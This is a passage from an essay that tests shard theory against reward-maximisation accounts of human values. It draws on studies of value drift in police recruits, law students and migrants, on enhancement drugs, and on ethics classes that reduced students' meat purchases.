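Judy Cameron and David Pierce had concluded from an earlier meta-analysis that rewards generally do little harm. Deci and his colleagues objected that the analysis had mixed interesting tasks with dull ones, in which people had no interest to lose. When Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko separated the two in 2001, they also found that promised, tangible rewards reduced interest in enjoyable tasks if they were only loosely tied to how well people did. Rewards increased interest in dull tasks. The remaining disagreement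 is mostly about how often the harmful combination occurs outside the laboratory. Many of the experiments also measured interest only once, soon after a single session, so they provide little evidence about whether a value has changed permanently.

The gym studies tested for the same effect, since paying people to exercise might make it less enjoyable for those who already like it. Most participants hardly exercised beforehand, so they had little interest to lose. The best evidence comes from the regular visitors in San Diego whom Charness and Gneezy required to go eight times. Their attendance fell from 1.9 to 1.7 visits a week, while regular visitors in the control group went slightly more often than before. The difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09, one-tailed), and the eight-visit group included only 11 regular visitors.

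## Entering a new profession or country: whether values drift and whether people resist

Someone who joins the police or emigrates gets new rewards every day for years, whereas paying people to go to the gym changes one reward for a month. Lasting changes in values should therefore be easier to find in recruits and emigrants. Shard theorists count such a change as value drift only if it affects the shards active in everyday situations.

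On this definition, a soldier who craves heroin only where he used to smoke it doesn't count as having drifted when he is back home, because that shard is rarely active in his daily life. Drift also needn't be bad, since a man who signs up for anger management hopes to shift the balance of his shards.

### Drifting without noticing

Alice, an atheist, converts after going to church with her boyfriend Rick. This story is hard to believe if all her shards share one world model, because that model should predict the conversion and make the prediction available to her atheist shard. One reply is that much planning happens below awareness, and a prediction made for one shard may not reach the others. That is possible, but the theory doesn't say which predictions the shards share, so the same reply could be used to defend almost any story of self-deception.

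In a simpler version, her desire for approval influences her without any planning. She feels bad when Rick seems disappointed and good when she thinks of something that would please him. So going to church keeps coming to mind as an attractive idea, and she finds reasons to go, as people do for things they already want.

An economist who follows Stigler and Becker would deny that her tastes changed. On this view, she always wanted company and Rick's affection, and church became an easy way to get both. If those were her only reasons for going, we would expect her to stop when she and Rick broke up. If she kept going, the economist could say that a year of services had taught her to enjoy them, as practice teaches a music lover to enjoy music. A shard theorist would say instead that she had grown attached to church.

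### Police recruits, students and migrants

Police officers may value authority more than other people do because people who already value it join the police (selection) or because the job changes them (socialisation), and only socialisation is drift. In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014) separated the two by measuring people's values just after they entered a new setting and again later. Their questionnaires covered ten broad values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as power, benevolence (caring for the people one knows) and self-direction (thinking and acting independently).

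The first group were police trainees in England, who answered a values questionnaire in their second week, before they had worked alongside experienced officers. They already valued power and conformity more than other Britons their age did, and self-direction less. Nine months later they had done some police work, including arrests, but none of the ten values measured had changed significantly. Only 39 trainees answered both times, so the study could reliably detect a change of about half a standard deviation but could have missed a smaller one.

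The second group were 131 psychology students and 65 business students, whom the researchers followed from their first year to their third. At the start, the psychology students cared more about other people's welfare and less about power than the business students did. Prospective students of the two subjects already differed in the same way 8–11 months before their courses began, so rapid socialisation in the first weeks probably doesn't explain the difference. Over that time, neither set of students moved further towards the values of their future profession.

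Psychology students who were considering a money-making career by their third year had come to value benevolence less, and those considering management had come to value power more. Bardi and colleagues can't tell whether the students were drawn to these careers because their values had changed, or whether their values changed because they expected to enter them.

The third group, Polish migrants to Britain, changed the most. The researchers surveyed them three times at nine-month intervals, starting within three months of their arrival. The analysis covers the 151 people who answered all three surveys and stayed in Britain. At the first survey, they already differed from people in Poland on six of the eight values where the researchers expected a difference, mostly in the direction of British values. Two values changed significantly over the next 18 months. The scores below show how important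 each value was compared with the person's other values.

| Value | People in Poland | Migrants on arrival | Migrants 18 months later | People in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Power | −0.67 | −1.39 | −1.08 | −0.93 |

Neither change looks much like migrants adopting the values of their new country. They were close to the British on self-direction when they arrived and then overshot them. They initially valued power less than people in either Britain or Poland, so the later rise brought them closer to both. Perhaps people who had just given up their jobs and standing played down power for a while. All ten values taken together give better evidence of socialisation, because the difference between the migrants and the British fell from 0.31 to 0.16 on the researchers' measure of effect size.

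Bardi and colleagues suggest that values change when many parts of life change at once. A new police officer who values independence can still pursue it through her hobbies, whereas a migrant has a new job, new acquaintances and a new language. This fits the shard model well, because the officer's hobbies keep reinforcing the same values as before. But the study compared only three groups, which differed in many other ways.

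According to the reward-maximisation model, migrants respond to new rewards. If Britain offers more chances to act independently, people with unchanged tastes will act independently more often. The model explains less clearly why they would also rate independence as more important. Its supporters could say that migrants learned how much they enjoyed independence, or that practice made them better at using their freedom.

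Selection doesn't favour either model. Recruits who like enforcing rules may join the police because they expect to enjoy the work, as reward maximisation predicts, or because a learned attachment to rules draws them to it, as the shard model predicts. Nor does selection show that people protect their values. Someone might stay out of the police because she would hate the work, or because she might come to love ordering people about. Only the second reason involves protecting her values, and the study doesn't distinguish between them.

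### What happens to law students

Law school may do more damage to people's values. *Does legal education have undermining effects on law students?* (Sheldon and Krieger, 2004) found that new law students were happier than a comparison group of undergraduates, but their well-being had fallen sharply by the end of the first year. They also became less interested in the work for its own sake. The fall in well-being was associated with caring more about appearance and less about serving the community. The declines persisted through the second and third years, and the basic pattern recurred among first-year students at a second law school.

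Growing older probably doesn't explain this, since Sheldon found in 2005 that college students moved away from values such as status and appearance during their studies. Law school therefore seems a fairly good example of drift, roughly the kind that Udell's student feared when she turned down her offer.

However, the students' misery does not fit easily with a simple reinforcement account. If they came to care about appearance because it was rewarding, we might expect them to enjoy themselves more. A shard theorist can answer that a compliment still rewards an unhappy student, perhaps especially an unhappy one, and that overall well-being is a poor guide to individual rewards.

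The students who were most interested in the work got the best grades, but good grades then predicted a shift in career plans away from public service and towards lucrative jobs. Stigler and Becker would easily explain this shift without a change in tastes. Suppose a year of public service is worth 3 units to a student and the salary from an ordinary commercial job is worth 2, so she chooses public service. If top grades then bring her an offer with a salary worth 5, she takes that instead. On the shard picture, the grades may have rewarded the students for competing and winning.

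These explanations predict different choices when both jobs pay the same. A student whose values haven't changed should still prefer public service, while one whose values have drifted may not. But a student could also lose that preference without her values changing if she had learned, for example, that legal aid lawyers can do little for most of their clients. So researchers would need to ask her what she thinks each job is like, as well as which she wants.

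### Stability over the years

Most longitudinal research finds less drift than this. People who value tradition more than their peers usually still do so years later, even after major life changes. Average changes are small and seldom match what theories predict. *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife* (Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle, 2014) found no steady trend in middle-aged people's values. The respondents had lived through many kinds of good and bad events, but these were unrelated to changes in their values. Stockard and her co-authors suggest that stable values may even have helped the respondents through hard times.

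Averages can hide drift, though. If half the police trainees came to value security more and half came to value it less, the average wouldn't move. Something like this may have happened, because trainees' security scores at the start barely predicted their scores nine months later. The correlation was only 0.12. With 39 trainees, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.4, but that would still be low. Bardi and colleagues point out that the job protects society but puts the officer in danger, so it could push people either way.

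A shard theorist would expect differences like these because each officer has a different history of reinforcement. A reward-maximisation theorist would expect them too if officers learn different things about the job.

The questionnaires also measure something narrower than what shard theorists mean by a value. Respondents rate how important authority is as a guiding principle in their lives. An officer might acquire a strong urge to assert himself when he is in uniform and still honestly give authority the same rating as before. A null result is therefore only moderate evidence against the shard picture, and for the same reason shard theorists can't rely too heavily on the findings about migrants.

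### Judging a future self by present values

If law school makes people as unhappy as Sheldon and Krieger found, someone who only wants pleasure should turn it down, as Udell's student did. Her choice helps more in deciding between the two models if we assume she would have come to enjoy the life she turned down.

Suppose that helping a tenant is worth 4 to her now and a compliment from a senior lawyer is worth 1. In a modest career, she would help one tenant and get one compliment a week. At a big firm, she would get three compliments a week and help no tenants. The modest career scores 5 a week by her present values, and the firm scores 3. But a few years at the firm would reverse her values, so that helping a tenant was worth 1 and a compliment was worth 4. The firm would score 12 a week by those new values.

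A signal-seeker who foresees this should go to the firm, since she will feel the 12. Becker and Murphy's planner should go too. Its utility function never changes but depends on past experience, so the planner counts a taste for compliments as a benefit before acquiring it. Someone who takes up the piano hoping to come to love it reasons the same way.

A student who judges the future by her present values stays away from the firm. Shards would produce this choice, since she cares about helping tenants now and the firm offers no chance to do it. But a single goal of helping tenants could also produce it, and so can the planning version, which also judges futures by present estimates. Resistance to a pleasant change in values is therefore evidence against the signal-seeking version and against Stigler and Becker, but it doesn't show that people have shards.

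It might be possible to distinguish shards from the planning version by introducing her to many lawyers who once had the same fear and are now delighted with their lives. Their delight is information about future reward, so a value function that estimates reward should raise the firm's score. A shard for helping tenants shouldn't respond, because the lawyers' delight doesn't help any tenants. If most people in her position changed their minds after meeting such lawyers, that would favour the planning version.

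### Pills that would change a person's character

*Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their own traits. People were much more reluctant to improve traits they saw as fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists the traits in order, with reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness as the least fundamental and self-confidence, empathy and kindness as the most. The worry people mentioned most often was authenticity.

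The drugs offered more kindness, which someone who values kindness should welcome, so it is not obvious that these people are guarding their values. A shard theorist has to say that her other values weighed against it, because a much kinder person might neglect her own ambitions. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias gave much the same explanation without mentioning shards, arguing that better concentration helps with almost any goal, whereas extra kindness gets in the way of every goal except being kind. That explanation is also compatible with reward maximisation.

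Another commenter suspected that people don't like to admit they need more empathy or confidence. That reluctance would explain the results even if people had no concern for the future. A drug that reduced kindness while making life more pleasant would be a better test, because people could refuse it without admitting a deficit, and their kindness shard would give them a clear reason to refuse.

Riis and colleagues also found that people no longer preferred to improve the less fundamental traits when an advertising slogan presented the drug as enabling their true selves rather than enhancing them. If people had been weighing what the drug would do to their values, the slogan shouldn't have made so much difference, unless it changed what they thought the drug did.

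A larger study found a much weaker effect. Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues (2018), in *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair*, asked 894 people to imagine using a fictional brain stimulator with no side effects, either on themselves or on someone else. Overall, people were as willing to change fundamental traits as less fundamental ones. But on a five-point scale, people choosing for themselves were about 0.17 points less willing to change fundamental traits, while people choosing for others were about 0.18 points more willing.

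So people seem slightly protective of their own character, and quite happy for everyone else to become kinder. A signal-seeker would also like to live among kinder people. But the figures combine improving healthy people with repairing damage after a brain injury. If people are guarding their values, they should want enhanced kindness less than enhanced reflexes, but restored kindness more than restored reflexes, because regaining lost kindness would return them to who they were.

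Some of the reluctance to take such drugs has nothing to do with values. Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Human Enhancement Technologies*, surveyed 5,614 American adults about technologies for health, productivity and appearance. People were less willing to use a technology to enhance themselves than to restore something they had lost, and this difference was about as large as the one severe side effects made. This can't explain why Riis's participants preferred some enhancements to others, but it makes refusing an enhancement weak evidence that someone wants to protect their character.

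### How much people expect to change

People can only resist changes they see coming. In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported that people of all ages thought their personality, values and preferences had changed a lot in the past ten years but would change little in the next ten. They called this the end of history illusion. In one study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band play in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago play now.

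If the illusion is real, it helps shard theorists explain how people's values can drift even though they care about their present ones, since they rarely see a threat to them. The illusion is also consistent with people being reward maximisers who predict the future poorly.

The evidence depends on comparing memories with predictions, and both can mislead. People may exaggerate how different they used to be. Someone who expects to change but doesn't know how may sensibly predict no change. If her concern for tradition is equally likely to rise or fall by 2 points, her best single guess is that it will stay the same, even though it is certain to change. This can't be the whole explanation, because Quoidbach and his co-authors found the same pattern when they asked people how much they had changed or would change overall. But if values are as stable as most longitudinal studies suggest, people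 who expect to keep theirs may be roughly right.

### Resisting once the change has begun

Someone who doesn't foresee a change may still notice it early. Suppose a man who loves mathematics takes ketamine before an evening of study. He enjoys himself but learns nothing. The enjoyment strengthens his tendency to take ketamine, but he also discovers that it ruins his work. If one dose adds 1 to his motivation to take the drug and his attachment to mathematics now subtracts 3, he won't do it again. On this account, people can try many things without much drift, because they learn the consequences faster than a new shard can grow. This safeguard should fail when the consequences are slow to appear, as they might be for a young lawyer gradually losing interest in her old friends.

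Shard theorists also think that people can influence what a reward strengthens by controlling what they think about when it arrives. In their most extreme example, captors try to turn a man into an addict by stimulating his reward circuitry, but he comes out kinder because he spent the time vividly imagining that he was saving a puppy. They concede that people probably can't deceive their own brains that thoroughly. The young lawyer could try a milder version by thinking about the client she helped, rather than the praise, whenever a partner praises her.

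The shard theorist who practises something like this says the method rests on a hunch. Researchers could test it fairly easily by teaching it to half of a class of new law students and checking whether those students were as interested in public service a year later as when they arrived.

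## Students who hear arguments against eating meat

Someone who joins the police gets years of new rewards that could change her values. A class on the ethics of eating meat takes about an hour and doesn't change how the bacon in the canteen tastes. If students buy less bacon after the class, its taste can't explain the change.

### An hour of philosophy and a record of lunches

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubted that such a class would change what anyone ate, because the arguments seem to make little difference to the people who know them best. In a survey of professors described in Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?*, almost 60 per cent of ethicists said it was wrong to eat the meat of mammals, compared with under 20 per cent of professors outside philosophy, but the groups differed much less in what they ate. Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, who had both taught the subject,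 expected the class to work. (Singer is probably the best-known philosophical advocate of vegetarianism.)

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports on 1,143 students in four philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an article arguing that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. These students discussed the article for 50 minutes and could watch a short film. The others did the same with an article by Singer arguing that people should give money to charity instead of spending it on luxuries. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students, who didn't know that anyone would look at their purchases.

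For *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer taught the same argument to 730 more students and showed the film to about half of them. They had receipts for only 113 of these students, whom they compared with 226 students who hadn't taken the classes.

The economists Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante used a different argument at Occidental College in Los Angeles. Five of ten economics classes heard a talk on how meat harms the climate and people's health, and the other five heard one on economic inequality. The table shows the share of purchases that contained meat. The Riverside figures leave out anything under $4.99, to exclude most snacks.

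| Experiment | Taught about meat: before | After | Comparison group: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside, first | 51.6% | 45.3% | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| Riverside, second | 50.7% | 41.8% | 52.0% | 53.0% |
| Occidental, first year | about 58% | about 54% at first | 65–67% | 65–67% |

Hardly anyone became a vegetarian. In the first Riverside experiment, the researchers found one student who had bought meat before the class and only vegetarian food after it. The rest of the change came from many students eating somewhat less meat.

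Each experiment has weaknesses. At Riverside, only some of the students were assigned to a discussion at random, and the second comparison group wasn't randomly chosen. The first team also gave students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. About 10 per cent of those who used it in each group bought something vegetarian or vegan, but so few used it that the researchers could easily have missed an effect of five percentage points. At Occidental, Jalil and his colleagues randomised classes rather than individual students, so one or two unusual classes could have had a large influence on the result. The students who heard about meat also ate less of it to begin with.

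Three experiments with the same result are still better evidence than one. The receipts are also more reliable than what people say about their diets. In the second Riverside experiment, students who said they would eat factory-farmed meat at most once a week kept buying meat in about a third of their larger purchases.

### Three years later

The Riverside effect showed no sign of fading, but the records covered only a few weeks or months. *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante, 2023) followed 213 students through about 103,000 meals. Relative to the control group, a talk on climate change reduced the share of meals with meat by 4.6 percentage points in the first year, 6.4 in the second and 9.7 in the third.

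The average reduction rose when some students graduated early, because they had responded less to the talk. The students probably weren't becoming steadily more committed, since the reduction among the 145 who stayed for all three years was between 7.5 and 9.7 points each year.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues say that the students were back to roughly their old level of meat-eating by the end of the first year, whereas The Vegan Society's *Research briefing* reports that the change was still statistically significant over the full academic year. The two accounts may rest on different comparisons, since the share of meals with meat can return to its old level and still be lower than it would have been without the talk.

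Students could easily change what they ate. Every food counter in the dining halls had a vegetarian option, and the menus stayed much the same for three years. According to Faunalytics' *Saving The Planet, One Meal At A Time*, the plant-based meals cost the same as the others. The speaker had given students a list of the plant-based meals.

### How much to expect from an argument

Most attempts to persuade people to eat less meat do worse than this. Seth Green, Benny Smith and Maya Mathur pooled the most rigorous randomised trials they could find and estimated an average effect of about 0.07 standard deviations. At that size, about 53 per cent of the people who received the message would eat less meat than the average person who hadn't, compared with 50 per cent if the message did nothing. They concluded that no type of message had been shown to work well. Trials aimed only at reducing red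 and processed meat had a larger effect, 0.25 standard deviations, but Faunalytics' *Convincing People To Stop Eating Meat Isn't Easy* points out that people may have switched to chicken or fish.

The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"* (2025) praises the statistics but criticises how the team searched for trials. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, objects that the team left out small studies unnecessarily and often had to guess at effect sizes. These problems make the average effect less certain, but they give no reason to think the true effect is large.

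A good argument can also fail. The Riverside students who had read Singer's case against luxuries were slightly less inclined to give up luxuries than those who had read about meat. They may have resented the argument, or realised how much they would have to sacrifice to follow it. So an argument can change what some people do in favourable conditions, but a theory of motivation also has to explain why arguments usually change so little.

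The Occidental talk spent about 20 minutes on heart disease, diabetes and other health risks, and a signal-seeker who wants a long and pleasant life would eat less meat after hearing that. The Occidental experiment has the best evidence of a lasting change, but self-interest could explain that change. The Riverside article was about animals, so a signal-seeker would need another reason to respond to it, such as guilt or the approval of friends.

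### Whether meat becomes disgusting

The arguments may, however, change how rewarding bacon is. If an argument makes people find meat disgusting, it devalues bacon for them, as lithium chloride devalued the pellets for the rats, but without making anyone sick.

In 1997 the psychologist Paul Rozin, with Maureen Markwith and Caryn Stoess, compared people who avoided meat for moral reasons with people who avoided it for their health. The moral vegetarians found meat more disgusting and avoided a wider range of animal foods. Rozin and his colleagues used the term moralisation for the process by which a matter of taste becomes a matter of right and wrong. They had also expected moral vegetarians to like meat less than health vegetarians did, but found no clear difference.

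Squeamish people might give up meat because it disgusts them and find moral reasons afterwards. Daniel Fessler and colleagues tested this in 2003 by asking people how easily they were disgusted in general. Moral vegetarians weren't unusually squeamish, so Fessler concluded that their moral views caused their disgust at meat. That inference is reasonable, but a survey at a single point in time can't show directly which came first.

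Matthew Feinberg and colleagues (2019) tracked students' changing views through a university course that covered the suffering of farm animals, and showed videos about meat to participants in two further studies. People were more likely to start seeing meat as a moral issue if thinking about it made them feel emotions such as guilt or disgust, and if they connected it with a principle they already held. The team called the second process moral piggybacking.

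Shard theorists would expect piggybacking, because on their theory an argument works by engaging a value someone already has. The emotions fit Byrnes's version of reward maximisation better. On his account, the thought of a suffering pig can trigger a negative reward, much as the thought of a spider can. A new feeling of disgust would also explain why someone keeps avoiding bacon after forgetting the details of the argument.

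Disgust is a poor explanation for the Riverside students' behaviour, though. Someone who found meat revolting would be unlikely to keep buying it in more than 40% of their larger purchases.

### Showing people a conflict in their own values

The psychologist Milton Rokeach tried to change people's values by pointing out a conflict between them. In an experiment he published in 1971, students at Michigan State University ranked 18 values, including freedom, equality and a comfortable life. Rokeach then showed some of them that other students had ranked freedom first and equality eleventh. He suggested that students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's. He also showed them that people who supported civil rights tended to rank equality higher, and invited them to compare these results with their own rankings.

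The session took less than an hour. More than a year later, equality had risen further in these students' rankings than in those of a control group, who had only ranked the values. Months after the session, both groups received a letter inviting them to join the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The letter had no visible connection to the experiment. More than twice as many students responded from the group that had seen the comparison as from the control group.

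If the result is right, it counts against Udell's tentative view that people can't uproot their values by reflection alone, because these students had done little more than reflect. He could answer that the session only made them more aware of an existing concern for equality, and that later rewards, such as making friends in the civil rights movement, strengthened it. But those rewards would have come after the students had begun to act differently.

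Rokeach thought people changed because they were dissatisfied with themselves. A student who believes she is fair, and then sees that she ranks equality eleventh, has to change either her ranking or her opinion of herself. A signal-seeker might change the ranking to relieve the discomfort, but it is less clear why she would still answer letters from the NAACP months later, when nobody was reminding her of the conflict.

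The method has worked in some later studies. In 1979 Rokeach and his colleagues broadcast a half-hour television programme based on it. People who watched without interruption later gave more money to related causes than people who hadn't watched, though both groups had chosen whether to watch. In 1988 Shalom Schwartz, whose list of values the police study used, and Nava Inbar-Saban told overweight people that people who succeeded in losing weight tended to value wisdom above happiness. Participants who compared this with their own rankings lost more weight than others over two months, and largely kept it off for a year.

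Rokeach's explanation has less support than the effect itself. He also told the students how to interpret the table, and his sympathies must have been easy to guess, so they may have been responding to an authority as much as to a conflict. Most of this work was done long before psychologists began to register their analyses in advance, so a large modern replication of the original experiment would be stronger evidence than the older studies.

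### Guilt and approval

According to Scientific American, Schwitzgebel suspected that social influence had affected the Riverside students most, the film next and rational argument least. His co-authors thought that reason might have had a larger effect. In the first experiment, all the teaching assistants who led the discussions of meat were vegetarians, and some told their students so.

The second experiment makes the teachers' influence look less important. Most of its teaching assistants ate meat, and their students cut back on meat about as much as those taught by vegetarians. The film made no detectable difference to students' opinions. Meat fell from 30 to 21 per cent of all purchases among students who saw the film and from 30 to 25 per cent among those who didn't, though the decline among those who didn't was only just statistically significant.

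Classmates may still have influenced one another. At the end of each discussion, the teacher left the room and students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall, 39 per cent pledged, but the share in each group ranged from 5 to 79 per cent. In one room, a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the others.

Guilt could explain the purchases even if the students don't care about animals. Suppose a burger gives a student 5 units of pleasure and a falafel gives her 4. If the class makes her expect 2 units of guilt after a burger, she buys the falafel. We could test this by separating the feeling from the outcome, as Batson did in his experiments on helping. For example, we could let her choose whether to find out if the canteen's beef comes from a factory farm. She should want to find out if she wants less suffering,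 but if she only wants to avoid guilt, she should prefer not to know, because then she can enjoy the burger.

Some people seem to prefer not to know the consequences of eating meat. In *Climate Change and Diet*, Bose, Hills and Sgroi (2020) gave 1,220 Americans information about meat and the climate. The more meat people ate, the more they resisted the information, and the more likely they were to say it was morally wrong to show people the consequences of their behaviour. People who care only about how they feel might behave this way, but so might people whose attachment to meat affects what they are willing to believe, which is closer to the shard model. The study measured how much meat people planned to eat, not how much they ate.

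### Revising an estimate

Jalil and colleagues explain their result by saying that the students were uncertain about the consequences of eating meat and revised their beliefs when they heard the talk. Suppose a student prefers the taste of meat by 1 unit and values serious harm to the climate at −3. If she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that her meals do such harm, meat scores 1 − 0.6 = +0.4, and she buys it. If the talk raises the chance to 60 per cent, meat scores 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and she doesn't. De Font-Reaulx's man with the donut changes his mind in a similar way when he reads the label.

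On this account, her behaviour should change at once, stay changed while she believes what she heard, and change back if she learns that she was misinformed. Researchers could tell students, truthfully, that the canteen had switched to a farm that treats its animals well. Students who had revised an estimate because of the animals' suffering should buy more meat that day, while those who had come to find meat disgusting should not.

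The weak link between opinions and purchases is a problem for this explanation. In the first Riverside experiment, the correlation between thinking it unethical to eat factory-farmed meat and buying less meat was only 0.13, so opinion accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in how much meat students bought. The correlation must be weak partly because the receipts covered only some of what each student ate.

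The three-year result is also hard for the simplest planning version to explain. Suppose the talk lowers a student's estimate of a burger's reward from 5 units to 3. She still eats some burgers, and each one still brings her 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, her estimate rises to 4.3 after ten burgers. The Occidental students bought an average of 485 meals each, many of them with meat, so the talk's effect should have disappeared within months.

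A defender of reward maximisation can reply that thinking about the climate makes every burger a little less enjoyable, or that the student keeps a separate estimate of the harm. The second seems more likely, since few people feel displeasure at every lunch for three years. But then her choice depends partly on a harm she never experiences, and she can't use the rewards she gets at lunch to check or correct her estimate of it.

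### Bargaining over a rule

Udell describes moral reflection as bargaining among a person's shards, which ends in one rule that they all follow. A student's concern for animals might be active when she thinks about her dog but inactive in the canteen, where her liking for burgers decides what she eats. A rule about meat would give her concern some influence at lunch, as long as the rule also partly satisfied her liking for burgers.

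Suppose a student eats in the canteen five times a week. Her favourite meat dish is worth 5 more to her than the vegetarian alternative, and the other four meat dishes are each worth 2 more. Her concern for animals subtracts 3 from each meal with meat. Eating meat at all five meals totals 13 − 15 = −2, and never eating it totals 0. If she keeps her favourite and gives up the other four, the total is 5 − 3 = +2. A compromise like this would explain why so many students ate less meat and so few gave it up.

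But a planner who weighed each meal separately would also keep the favourite and drop the rest. To tell the two models apart, the canteen could serve an unusually good burger on a day when a student normally avoids meat. If its taste is worth 4, it scores 4 − 3 = +1, so a planner should buy it. A student whose shards have agreed on a rule should be more likely to refuse, because one exception could undo the agreement. A planner might also refuse if she feared that one exception would lead to others, so the experimenters would have to make clear that the burger was available only once.

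Shard theorists expect a person's more sophisticated shards to work around those too simple to bargain with, such as a habit of ordering a burger at a particular counter. The drinker does this when he plans a route that avoids the bar. If they are right, students who had decided to eat less meat should start going to different counters or restaurants. Researchers could check this in existing data, because the Riverside receipts recorded where each purchase took place.

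A picture of a pig beside the till would provide another test. If the student's concern for animals affects her lunch only when she thinks of them, the picture should reduce meat purchases among students who took the class, even if it gives them no new information. If the students had instead revised an estimate, they should already have taken the pig into account, so the picture should have little effect. The picture might also make people feel guilty, so the researchers would need to ask about that separately.

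The bargaining account is harder to test on students who go further than any of their existing values seemed to require. Udell's account does not specify which rule they will settle on. One student might conclude that she should avoid factory-farmed meat, and another that she should stop wearing leather. To predict each student's rule, shard theorists would have to measure her values before the class and explain how the bargaining works.
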